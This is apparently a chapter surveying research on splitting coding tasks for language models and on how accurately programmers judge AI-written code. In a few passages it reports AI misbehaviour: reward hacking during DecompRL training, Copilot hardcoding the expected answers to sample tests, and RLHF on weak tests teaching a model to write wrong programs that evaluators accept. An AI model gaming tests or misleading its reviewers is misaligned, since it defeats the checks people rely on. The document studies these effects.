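At least for short contest programs, once a plan has produced a correct program, parts that worked in one combination seem to rarely fail together in another. Decugis and colleagues took 20 such plans and identified the versions of each part that had appeared in a passing program. Of the 893 programs built entirely from these versions, 859 (96%) passed.

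Without the special training, splitting the code lowered success rates. Prompting Qwen 2.5 7B to plan and write functions separately reduced its success rate at about 4,000 tokens from 14% to 11%, and training then raised it to 18%. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the split format reduced the success rate on a second set of contest problems from 26.6% to 14.5% for the same number of tokens. Decugis and colleagues call this drop a "format tax" and suggest that unfamiliarity with the format explains part of it, since only 65% of the solutions in a common set of contest training data contain any functions. Even after training, Qwen did worse on easy problems than the original model.

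The training also tended to undo the splitting, because plans came to have fewer functions as it went on, and a plan with one function is just a whole program. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

DecompRL also doesn't reduce the computing needed to test programs. To obtain 512 programs, it generated about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, which cut generation from 2,100 seconds of computing to 42. Running the tests took about 11,900 seconds in both cases, so the total fell by only 15%. The saving is larger when generation is the bottleneck. With eight graphics processors and 128 test programs running at once, DecompRL was 3.6 times as fast. Decugis and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding solutions to hard problems, so that an ordinary model can then learn from them.

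### Splits that the model cannot use

A model can solve a whole problem and still fail on half of it. Xia and colleagues split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals. It solved both halves of 37 of those, but only one half of each of the other ten.

Splitting also helped with some problems that a model had failed. Claude 3 failed 11 of the 50 original problems, but solved both halves of six of them. Over all 50, though, GPT-4 solved 47 problems whole and only 37 in halves, and Claude 3 fell from 39 to 32. Gemini, the weakest of the eight models compared, rose from 19 to 23. These counts make splitting look better than it is, because nobody had to join the halves.

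Memorization may explain part of the loss. Solutions to HumanEval are widely available online, while the halves were new. Xia and colleagues suggest that the models had partly memorized answers and couldn't apply the ideas to smaller problems. If so, splitting a new task, which has no memorized answer, would do less harm than the experiment suggests.

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also fail because the task is split in a way that doesn't suit it. In the paper's tasks, a model must find a short program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. In one example, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. A planner proposes the list that the first step should produce, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and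 a solver then looks for a single operation that produces it.

A proposal from the planner can be nearly right and still be useless to the solver. The list [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the correct one in three of five places, but producing it would require turning one of the two 1s in the input into 0 and the other into −1. No available operation can do that, so the solver cannot succeed.

Without extra training, three language models gave mixed results on 200 such tasks:

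| Model | Solved directly | Solved in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 15 | 20 |

Each figure comes from one run, so solving two fewer tasks could easily be chance. Llama's gain is less likely to be chance, but the model still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

Zenkner and colleagues then trained two small planners from scratch for one fixed solver. One learned only to imitate the steps in reference solutions. The other also received a reward when its proposed step made the solver more likely to write the correct next line. On one set of tasks, the imitation-only planner proposed the reference step 79% of the time, and the solver then wrote the correct line 73% of the time. The rewarded planner proposed the reference step only 32% of the time, but the solver wrote the correct line 87% of the time. The share of whole tasks solved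 was 66.5% with the imitation-only planner and 73.6% with the rewarded one.

Reference steps still work well if a planner can reproduce them exactly. When the researchers supplied them directly, the same solver completed 94.7% of these tasks. But with the reference steps it failed some tasks that it could solve with the trained planner's steps. In one, the reference solution took five steps with a chain of subtractions, and the solver went wrong although every step was possible. With the trained planner's steps, it reached a four-step solution that avoided the chain.

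As a control, Zenkner and colleagues used text-editing tasks in which the order of the steps is fixed, and 94.1% were solved with either planner. This supports their explanation that the advantage comes from choosing among splits. It also implies that a split that works well for one model may work poorly for another, or for the same model after an upgrade.

### Descriptions that leave too much open

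A program split into six functions needs six descriptions instead of one, and each can be vague or wrong. For example, the request to remove duplicates in section one had two reasonable readings. If that function were part of a larger program, it could pass its own tests under one reading while the rest of the program relied on the other.

A plan printed in *DecompRL* contains a mistake of this kind. The task is to find the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in binary. For 5 the answer is 7 (111 in binary), and for 10 it is 15 (1111). The plan is to take the smallest power of two greater than or equal to n and subtract one. This works for 5 and 10, but for 8 the smallest such power is 8, so the plan gives 7 when the right answer is 15. The correct condition is "greater than n".

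The plan still led to correct programs, probably because the writer of each function also sees the original problem, so some versions can depart from the faulty description and happen to work together. Recombination can find these versions. But a person who checked each function against its description would reject a version of the first function that makes the program work and accept one that breaks it.

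### Parts that do not fit together

Classes are a hard test of generating code in parts because their functions, called methods, share stored data. Du and colleagues built the benchmark ClassEval in 2023 to study this. It contains 100 classes with 412 methods, according to *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024), and many of them rely on one another. A model can write a class all at once, write one method at a time with access to the earlier ones, or write each method separately, to be combined later.

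Faults in the benchmark affected the comparison. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) reports that, on a repaired version, writing one method at a time did almost as well as writing the whole class for most models, and better for some. The faults had hurt this approach most because each method becomes context for the next, so inconsistencies build up. Writing each method in isolation also worked better after the repairs but generally still did worse than the other approaches.

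*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 larger classes, averaging about 118 lines and nine methods. It added two strategies that first work out which methods depend on which. One then writes the simplest methods first, and the other starts with those that call the rest. The table shows the percentage of classes that passed every test on a single attempt.

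| Model | Whole class | One method at a time, in listed order | Simplest methods first | Top-level methods first | Methods in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 44.5 | 21.7 |

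Every model did worst when it wrote methods in isolation. The ordered strategies helped GPT-5.1 most, which was by far the weakest model at writing whole classes. Even so, its best result was below what the other four achieved without splitting. Kimi-K2 lost almost 14 points when it wrote the simplest methods first. Each result comes from one run with five samples per class, so differences of a point or two mean little. All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, which may need splitting even less.

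The researchers examined 500 classes in which some methods worked but the whole class failed. In 56% the main cause was faulty logic, and in 38% a method violated a condition that the rest of the class depended on. Fewer than 1% contained basic errors in syntax or names. In one class assembled from isolated parts, the setup code stored a session's identifier as `_session_id` but another method looked for `session_id`, so the combined code crashes even though each part looks fine by itself.

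Another method was supposed to read the name of a database table from the object's shared data. Instead, the model made the table an extra input, so every existing call to the method broke. The strategies that accounted for dependencies had fewer errors of this kind, but a larger share of their failures came from faulty logic.

A single mismatch can make many methods fail, which may also explain Gemini's 1.3%. When Gemini wrote whole classes, 80.5% of its methods passed their tests, but only 8.0% passed when it wrote them in isolation. Since it could write most of the methods correctly, the drop probably came from a mismatch in shared code, such as the setup, which would make every method that uses it fail.

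These results probably differ from the contest result, where 96% of recombined programs worked, because DecompRL's planner is instructed to describe any shared data and pass it to functions as an explicit input. In a class, the method descriptions may not mention shared data, so separate writers have to guess the same names for it. The 96% figure also covers only plans that had already produced a correct program.

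#### When each part has a proof

Getting parts of a program to fit together is still a problem with formal proofs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write specifications for multi-function programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each program has two to five functions that call one another without forming a loop, and the specifications must support a proof across the boundaries between functions.

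Suppose that the weather station's program sorts the readings and then takes the middle one as the median. The sorting function's postcondition is that the result is in ascending order, and the checker confirms this. The checker also confirms the median function, on the assumption that it receives all the readings in ascending order. But the proof for the whole program fails. An empty list is also in ascending order, so the sorting function's postcondition doesn't guarantee that the result contains any of the readings. The code may be correct, but the postcondition must also require the result to contain the same readings as the input.

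In the project's tests of 13 models on 300 programs, 99% of the output was valid Dafny code but only 7% passed the proof checker. The 92-point gap doesn't show how many failures come from joining parts, since a single function can also have valid syntax and fail the checker. To measure that, we need to compare these results with checks of the same functions one at a time, as in the experiment on chains of Rust functions in the previous section.

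### What it costs to repeat a failed part

Splitting a coding task can let the user repeat only the part that failed and keep the rest. Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems*, found that this depends on how the system handles the failure. They had GPT-4 repair three linked bugs in a two-file program and find out why an online payment service had run out of memory. These tasks involve diagnosis as well as writing code, but they raise the same question about repeated work.

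The researchers compared one large prompt with two split versions. When a step fails, the fixed version repeats it and the steps that depend on it. The selective version repeats only one step and reuses the stored results of the others. All three versions gave correct answers in all ten runs of each job, so the comparison is only about token use. Real failures were rare, so the researchers simulated them. The table gives the average number of tokens.

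| Job | Version | A run without failures | Repeating after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs | One prompt | 703 | 703 |
| | Fixed split | 2,181 | 933 |
| | Selective split | 2,225 | 460 |
| Diagnosing the service | One prompt | 904 | 904 |
| | Fixed split | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| | Selective split | 2,716 | 436 |

Recovering from a failure with the fixed split took 33% more tokens than starting again with one prompt in the first job, and 81% more in the second. The selective version reduced the tokens needed for recovery, but it uses about three times as many as one prompt when nothing goes wrong. In the first job it uses 1,522 extra tokens and saves 243 at each failure, so it would save tokens overall only with more than six failures per run. In the second job it would need about four. The researchers observed two natural failures in 140 steps.

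Splitting a job into parts could be worthwhile for longer jobs, because redoing the whole takes more work as it grows. Splitting could also help by raising the success rate, but not here, where every version already scored 100%. For short jobs that a model usually gets right, though, asking for the whole thing and starting again if it fails is the most efficient approach.

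## How accurately programmers judge generated code

Starting again after a failure requires noticing it, and programmers miss many failures. In the 2026 experiment by Kaufman and Murali, programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they felt about equally confident in both cases. (An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false.) People also overlooked many errors in a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT. The problem is not limited to code from language models, because people also missed many bugs that researchers had inserted by hand in another experiment.

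### Correct and incorrect assertions

The 86 participants all knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each judged up to ten items in an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. Each item contained a short HumanEval function, its docstring, a postcondition written as an assertion and, usually, a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour accurately. They typically spent about two minutes on each item. Kaufman and Murali don't report whether participants could run the code.

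The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result. The researchers left out postconditions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, so the sample lacked the errors that are easiest to spot.

| Postcondition | Judged correctly | Average time for right verdicts | Average time for wrong verdicts |
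|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect postcondition took about 26 seconds less than those who rejected it. This doesn't prove that the first group would have done better with more time, since working out what is wrong takes time.

Reviewers' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the postcondition or their verdict was correct. A team therefore couldn't improve its results by relying only on the verdicts reviewers felt sure about. Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with language models predicted accuracy.

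The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance were all about the comments. The gap between correct and incorrect postconditions surprised the researchers, who analysed it afterwards. Unplanned findings deserve more caution, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large (p < 0.001).

### A wrong assertion that looks right

The widest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. In the incorrect postcondition, `ret` stands for the function's result:

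```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

This code keeps each value in the first list that also appears in the second list and occurs once in the function's result, then sorts the kept values. The last condition counts copies in the function's result, not in the list the assertion builds, so it doesn't remove repeats, though it may appear to. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but both 1s in the first list meet the conditions, so the assertion compares [1] with [1, 1] and rejects the correct result.

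Only 10% of participants who saw this postcondition recognized that it was wrong. It works whenever the first list doesn't repeat any value it shares with the second. Both examples in the function's docstring meet this condition, so checking the postcondition against them would not reveal the error.

Ninety-two percent gave the right verdict on the correct alternative. This alternative requires every returned value to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats. It is correct in that it never rejects a right result, but incomplete because a faulty function that always returned an empty list would pass.

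Results for five of the functions show how much accuracy varied:

| What the function does | Recognized the correct postcondition | Recognized the incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the values that two lists share | 92% | 10% |
| Tells whether any two numbers are close together | 77% | 18% |
| Tells whether two strings of brackets can form a balanced one | 18% | 82% |
| Tells whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 75% |
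| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 60% |

The second row is the close-readings function from section one. For the brackets function, participants made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct postcondition 82% of the time. Each percentage is based on an average of only about 14 answers, and Kaufman and Murali chose these functions because they had the largest and smallest gaps, so the extremes are probably exaggerated.

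Still, people evidently tend to miss the same errors, which limits the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each accept 51% of wrong assertions and their mistakes are independent, both will accept a wrong one 26% of the time. But if each has a 90% chance of accepting the wrong postcondition for `common`, both will accept it 81% of the time. Majority voting would make matters worse, since at least two of three such reviewers would accept it 97% of the time.

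### Comments that explain the assertion

Kaufman and Murali prepared four comments for each postcondition. One matched it exactly, one was stricter, one was looser, and one both added and omitted conditions. A fifth version of the item had no comment.

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, comments did not improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Participants also spent longer on items with exact comments (about 115 seconds) than on items with no comments (94 seconds). When an assertion is wrong, an exact comment describes the same wrong condition, so the reader must still notice the error.

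Looser comments did some harm. One such comment, on the correct postcondition for `common`, left out the requirement that values must not repeat. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with looser comments and 62.7% of the time without a comment, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was also lower with looser comments than with exact ones, and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Yet average confidence rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with a looser one.

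GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote all the comments, and each comment restated the assertion in words. We can therefore learn little from the result about other kinds of explanation, such as an example input on which the assertion fails.

### How programmers reached their verdicts

To find out how people reason about assertions, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud as each judged postconditions for the five functions in the table above. Three were incorrect and two were correct, and all had exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English description first and then used the code to confirm it.

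Many participants compared the assertion with the description condition by condition. This works well when a condition is missing. One participant quickly saw that an assertion about three integers didn't check that the numbers were integers. The method works less well for `common`, where each requirement in the docstring seems to have a matching piece of code.

Participants also traced the logic step by step or tried example inputs. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, they used an example that it would wrongly reject. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. They were therefore less likely to try an example that would reveal an error if they did not already suspect one.

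Participants relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of their 50 judgments, and seven of those 12 were wrong. Of the other 38, four were wrong.

The ten programmers were right in 39 of 50 cases, or 78%. At the main experiment's accuracy rates, the figure for the same mix of postconditions would be about 56%. The group also showed no bias towards accepting postconditions, since they judged 29 incorrect and 30 were. Having to explain a verdict aloud may make people more careful, but ten people are too few to be sure, and these ten may have been better at the task or more motivated.

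### What a programmer's approval is worth

In the main experiment, the share of correct assertions that participants accepted (a) was 0.739, and their false acceptance rate (f) was 0.51. The table applies these rates to 1,000 assertions, using the formula from section one.

| | If half are correct | If 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 370 | 665 |
| Correct but rejected | 130 | 235 |
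| Incorrect but accepted | 255 | 51 |
| Incorrect and rejected | 245 | 49 |
| Share of accepted assertions that are correct | 59% | 93% |

When a reviewer accepts an assertion, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of about 1.45, which is the acceptance rate for correct assertions divided by the rate for incorrect ones. If half the assertions are correct before review, 59% of the accepted ones are correct. If 90% are correct before review, accepting only the approved ones raises that share only to 93%. Reviewers also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions, so in the 90% case they would reject nearly five correct assertions for every incorrect one they caught.

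In practice, programmers often look again at an assertion they have rejected, and they would then accept some of the good ones. The rates may also change when errors are rarer than in the experiment, where half of the postconditions were incorrect. People who expect few errors may accept more postconditions, both right and wrong.

Judging an assertion also differs from judging a program. An assertion is shorter, but it puts its logic in one dense statement, and participants could assume the function itself was correct. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on more complex code, but their experiment didn't test this.

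### Earlier experiments with ChatGPT and Codex

#### Errors in ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found errors in the code or explanations in 52% of its answers. Of the answers with errors, 54% reflected a misunderstanding of the question or its concepts and 28% had faulty code, so about 15% of all the answers contained a coding error.

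Twelve people, 11 of them students, then judged answers to some of these questions. Each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and got through about five. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight. Participants saw each ChatGPT answer alongside a human answer, without being told which was which. They could search the web and run code, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All of them ran some of the code.

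Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to identify 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. The study doesn't report how often they doubted correct answers, but we can work out an upper limit on the share of accepted answers that were correct. Of ChatGPT's 517 answers, 48% were correct. If people accepted all of those and 39% of the wrong ones, about 70% of the accepted answers would be correct. If they also rejected some correct answers, the share would be lower.

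Twelve participants are too few for a precise estimate, and the choice of eight questions could also have affected it. The researchers arrived at the 52% figure by comparing the answers with accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, which is less decisive than running all the code against tests. When they tried GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, it answered six correctly. Both models are long out of date, so neither error rate applies to current assistants.

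#### Security and confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex and had 14 others work without one. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Everyone had up to two hours and could run code and search the web. The table shows the percentage of submitted solutions with no security mistakes in the five tasks the researchers analysed.

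| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In every task, people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. However, only two people without the assistant had written insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 average is weak evidence by itself.

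Being able to run the code did not always help. One participant submitted the assistant's answer to the number task after it passed their tests, but the tests had missed that the program reserved too little memory for its result and could mishandle large numbers.

The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also analyzed each task separately in the same way, and no difference between the groups was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

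Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and analyzed code from 58 of them. Students with a Codex assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code students had written themselves, and 36% came from accepted suggestions.

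The choice of task may explain much of the difference. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their only C task. Both results also depend on the quality of the suggestions as well as on people's judgment. Neither experiment measured how often participants accepted secure and insecure suggestions, so neither gives values for a and f.

The suggestions have also changed since then. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication of an earlier test, in which 27.3% of suggestions were insecure, down from 36.5%. If people's judgment stays the same, better suggestions will lead to more secure code.

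### Whether AI code is a special case

People also miss errors that no language model wrote. In *Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023), 964 students in a first-year C course looked for bugs in three short functions. Each function was either correct or contained one bug that the researchers had inserted, such as a wrong comparison or a loop that ran past the end of a list. Students described what they thought each function was for and listed any errors they found, knowing there might be none.

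They found the bug in 34.5% of the faulty functions and rightly reported no errors in 92.8% of the correct ones. If we count every missed bug as an acceptance, we can compare these rates with those of the programmers who judged assertions:

| | Programmers judging AI-written assertions | Students judging functions with inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items accepted (a) | 73.9% | 92.8% |
| Incorrect items accepted (f) | 51.0% | 65.5% |
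| Change in the odds after approval (a/f) | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| Share of accepted items that are correct, if half are correct at first | 59% | 59% |

Approval was almost equally good evidence of correct code in both experiments. The students accepted more code, both correct and faulty, partly because MacNeil and colleagues counted a blank answer as judging the code correct. A student who left every answer blank would therefore have scored 100% on correct functions and 0% on faulty ones. Some students also reported the wrong error in a faulty function, so the actual rate of false acceptance was probably below 65.5%. The participants and tasks differed too, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but it gives no sign that AI-written errors are unusually hard to find.

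Experienced developers can also disagree about small changes, even when they can see a correct solution. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from automatic repair tools that predated large language models. Each developer spent up to an hour on 27 patches, or about two minutes per patch. They saw the original developer's correct patch, the relevant source code and the results of the failing tests, and had to decide whether the tool's patch was equivalent to the correct one.

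Five developers judged each patch, and all five gave the same definite verdict on 118 of them (62%). On another 37, at least one answered "I don't know" but the rest agreed. On the remaining 34, one developer said the patch was equivalent and another said it was not, so at least one of them was mistaken.

Full agreement among five people is hard to reach. Even if each gave the usual verdict 91% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree on only 62% of patches. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 dissenting developers to look again, without telling them that they had disagreed with the majority. Eight replied, and five of those changed their answer.

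These figures measure agreement, which can be high even when people are wrong, as with the incorrect postcondition for `common`. Still, having a correct solution to compare against seems to make wrong code easier to reject. Of the 152 patches that a majority judged incorrect, only 20 (13%) were called correct by at least one developer. Of the 35 that a majority judged correct, 12 (34%) were called incorrect by at least one developer.

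One reason programmers doubt correct patches may be that a bug can have several good repairs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the human developer's version. It also cites evidence that patches written by novice programmers can pass the tests used to create them and then fail others, so people also write plausible but wrong code.

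None of these experiments had the same people judge human-written and AI-written errors in the same functions without knowing which were which. Such a comparison could show whether AI-written errors are harder to find, or whether people relax their standards when they know an AI wrote the code. Kaufman and Murali suggest that a tendency to accept AI output may have contributed to their results, but their experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison.

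### Code from current models

Few controlled experiments have measured how well people judge code from recent models. Kaufman and Murali published theirs in 2026 but used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, used functions from Code Llama, which was already old by then. Their participants were 32 students in introductory programming courses. The students read a description and then a function, and predicted what the function would return for three inputs. About half of the functions were wrong.

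Zi and colleagues measured whether beginners could follow generated code. The students succeeded on 32.5% of 160 tasks, but each task required several predictions, so most of their individual predictions may have been right. Following code is also a different skill from deciding whether to accept it, since a programmer can sometimes reject a function after spotting one mistake, without understanding the rest.

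A stronger model's errors may be harder to catch, as GPT-4's were for the original HumanEval tests in section one. Nobody has shown that this is true for human reviewers, but if it is, review would help much less. If 95% of code is correct and a reviewer judges it at the rates from the assertion experiment, 96.5% of the accepted code will be correct. If harder errors raised the false acceptance rate from 51% to 70%, that share would be only 95.3%, and the reviewer would still reject a quarter of the correct code.

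## Why wrong code looks right

Code Llama, an open model from 2023, made a different mistake on the close-readings problem from section one. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show a version that compares only numbers that are next to each other in the list. In outline, such a function does this, where `zip` pairs each number with the one after it:

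```python
for current, following in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
    if abs(current - following) < threshold:
        return True
return False
```

This code gives the right answer for all three lists in section one. With a threshold of 0.5, it fails for [1.0, 5.0, 1.2] because 1.0 and 1.2 are close but not next to each other. Adding one line to sort the numbers first would make it correct, since the closest values in a sorted list are always neighbours.

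Wrong code can have clear names, a familiar loop and correct results on a few examples. These features are evidence that code is correct only if they are more common in correct code than in wrong code. If 95% of correct functions and 94% of wrong ones have clear names, seeing clear names multiplies the odds that a function is correct by 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01.

Good style is probably better evidence of correctness in human code than in a model's code, because a programmer who chooses names carefully may also check the logic carefully. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it picks up the naming and layout of published code whether or not it can solve the problem. Familiar structure can also mislead. Programmers often sort a list and then compare neighbours, so someone who recognizes the loop above may not notice that the sorting step is missing.

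An explanation is weak evidence that code is right, because a model can also explain wrong code fluently. In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, comments didn't make programmers more accurate, but some made them more confident.

### Readable code with bugs in it

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs with sections written by an early version of Copilot. The researchers had picked prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and the sections contained 12 bugs in total. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the bugs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

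Although every generated section had at least one bug, 11 of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability, and some found it more readable than human code. In a zoo-management program, the code that created a lion tried to set the colour of its feathers instead of its fur. In a path-finding program, Copilot wrote the expected answers to the sample tests into the code instead of calculating them, so the program would pass those tests but fail on almost any other input.

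The researchers told half the participants that a model had written the code. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized a model wrote it. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). Informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer looking closely at the code and text, about 254 seconds per program compared with 207.

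Kaufman and Murali suggested that people may tend to accept AI output, but here people who knew about the AI were more careful. Labelling code as AI-generated may therefore help. However, every section in this experiment was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help. The informed group might also have rejected more correct code if there had been any. With only 14 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

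### Training a model on the tests that people try

People usually test code on only a few easy inputs, which weakens what should be a better check than reading it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards a model for passing such checks. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train with an automatic substitute.

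Wen and colleagues watched how people judged programs so that they could design a substitute for human judgment when training a model. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The easiest tests were the two that the model's programs passed most often before training. The problems came from APPS, a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests each.

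This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). Passing all the tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so the evaluators' approval was a better guide to whether a program passed two easy tests than to whether it was correct.

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model that is now out of date. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions, then trained it with the two-test reward. Ten students experienced in Python judged whether its programs were correct, without knowing which it had written before the reward training and which after. The students had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts.

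| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the share of correct programs hardly changed. The false acceptance rates cover only the about 100 problems that the model got wrong both before and after, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the rise. The students also spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either.

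Even if the students had accepted every correct program, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 3.4 before the training (1/0.296) and 2.1 after it (1/0.479).

Before the training, wrong programs typically failed a student's first test, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The later wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small functions that the main one calls) and more complicated branches and loops. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

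In one case, a student found a missing condition in a program by reading its clearly separated parts. A later program was harder to read and passed all three of the student's tests, so the student accepted it, although it passed only 32.6% of the full test suite, compared with 58.1% for the earlier one.

Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, but with so few people the increase in the overall error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

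### Cut-off prompts and short programs

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the project's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found faults in the training. The software limited programming prompts to 384 tokens, which cut off the end of 30% to 35% of them. A model can't reliably solve a problem from only part of its description, but it may still produce code that passes two easy tests.

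The software also limited each program to 384 tokens. Programs that ran over the limit would be incomplete and earn no reward, so training favored dense code. Helper functions use extra tokens, which alone might explain why they became rarer. If so, the code became less readable because of the limit, not because of pressure to win approval.

Chandna and colleagues also repaired one version of the experiment and got the opposite result, with the trained model becoming much more accurate. But that version involved answering questions about stories, where the faults were much worse. They repeated neither the training for programming nor any of the tests with human evaluators.

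Another experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some evidence that the reward mattered. When they rewarded the model for passing all of a problem's tests, the share of correct programs rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than it had with weak tests. If the same length limits applied, as seems likely, they can't explain the whole effect. They may still have made it larger, because a weak test helps a model more when it can't see the whole problem. The results show that training on weak tests can make errors harder to catch, but the 18-point rise is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

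The 29.6% false acceptance rate is more reliable because Wen and colleagues measured it on programs from before the disputed training. Students who could run the code for up to ten minutes accepted roughly three in ten wrong programs, even though nobody had trained the model to pass their checks. Chandna and colleagues also found that the starting model solved about 35% of problems, close to the original result. But they note that length limits could also have affected the earlier imitation training, whose code wasn't published. If those limits made the model write incomplete programs, students would probably have found these easy to reject, so the rate for complete programs could be higher.

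### Highlighting uncertain code

If ordinary cues don't help much, an editor might provide better ones, for example by highlighting the tokens to which the model gave low probabilities, so that programmers check them first. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each had up to ten minutes to repair each of three faulty programs written by Codex.

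Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with low-probability tokens highlighted, and once with the tokens most likely to need editing highlighted. To choose the tokens most likely to need editing, the researchers had other programmers repair the same three programs, then highlighted any token that at least four out of six had changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
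|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

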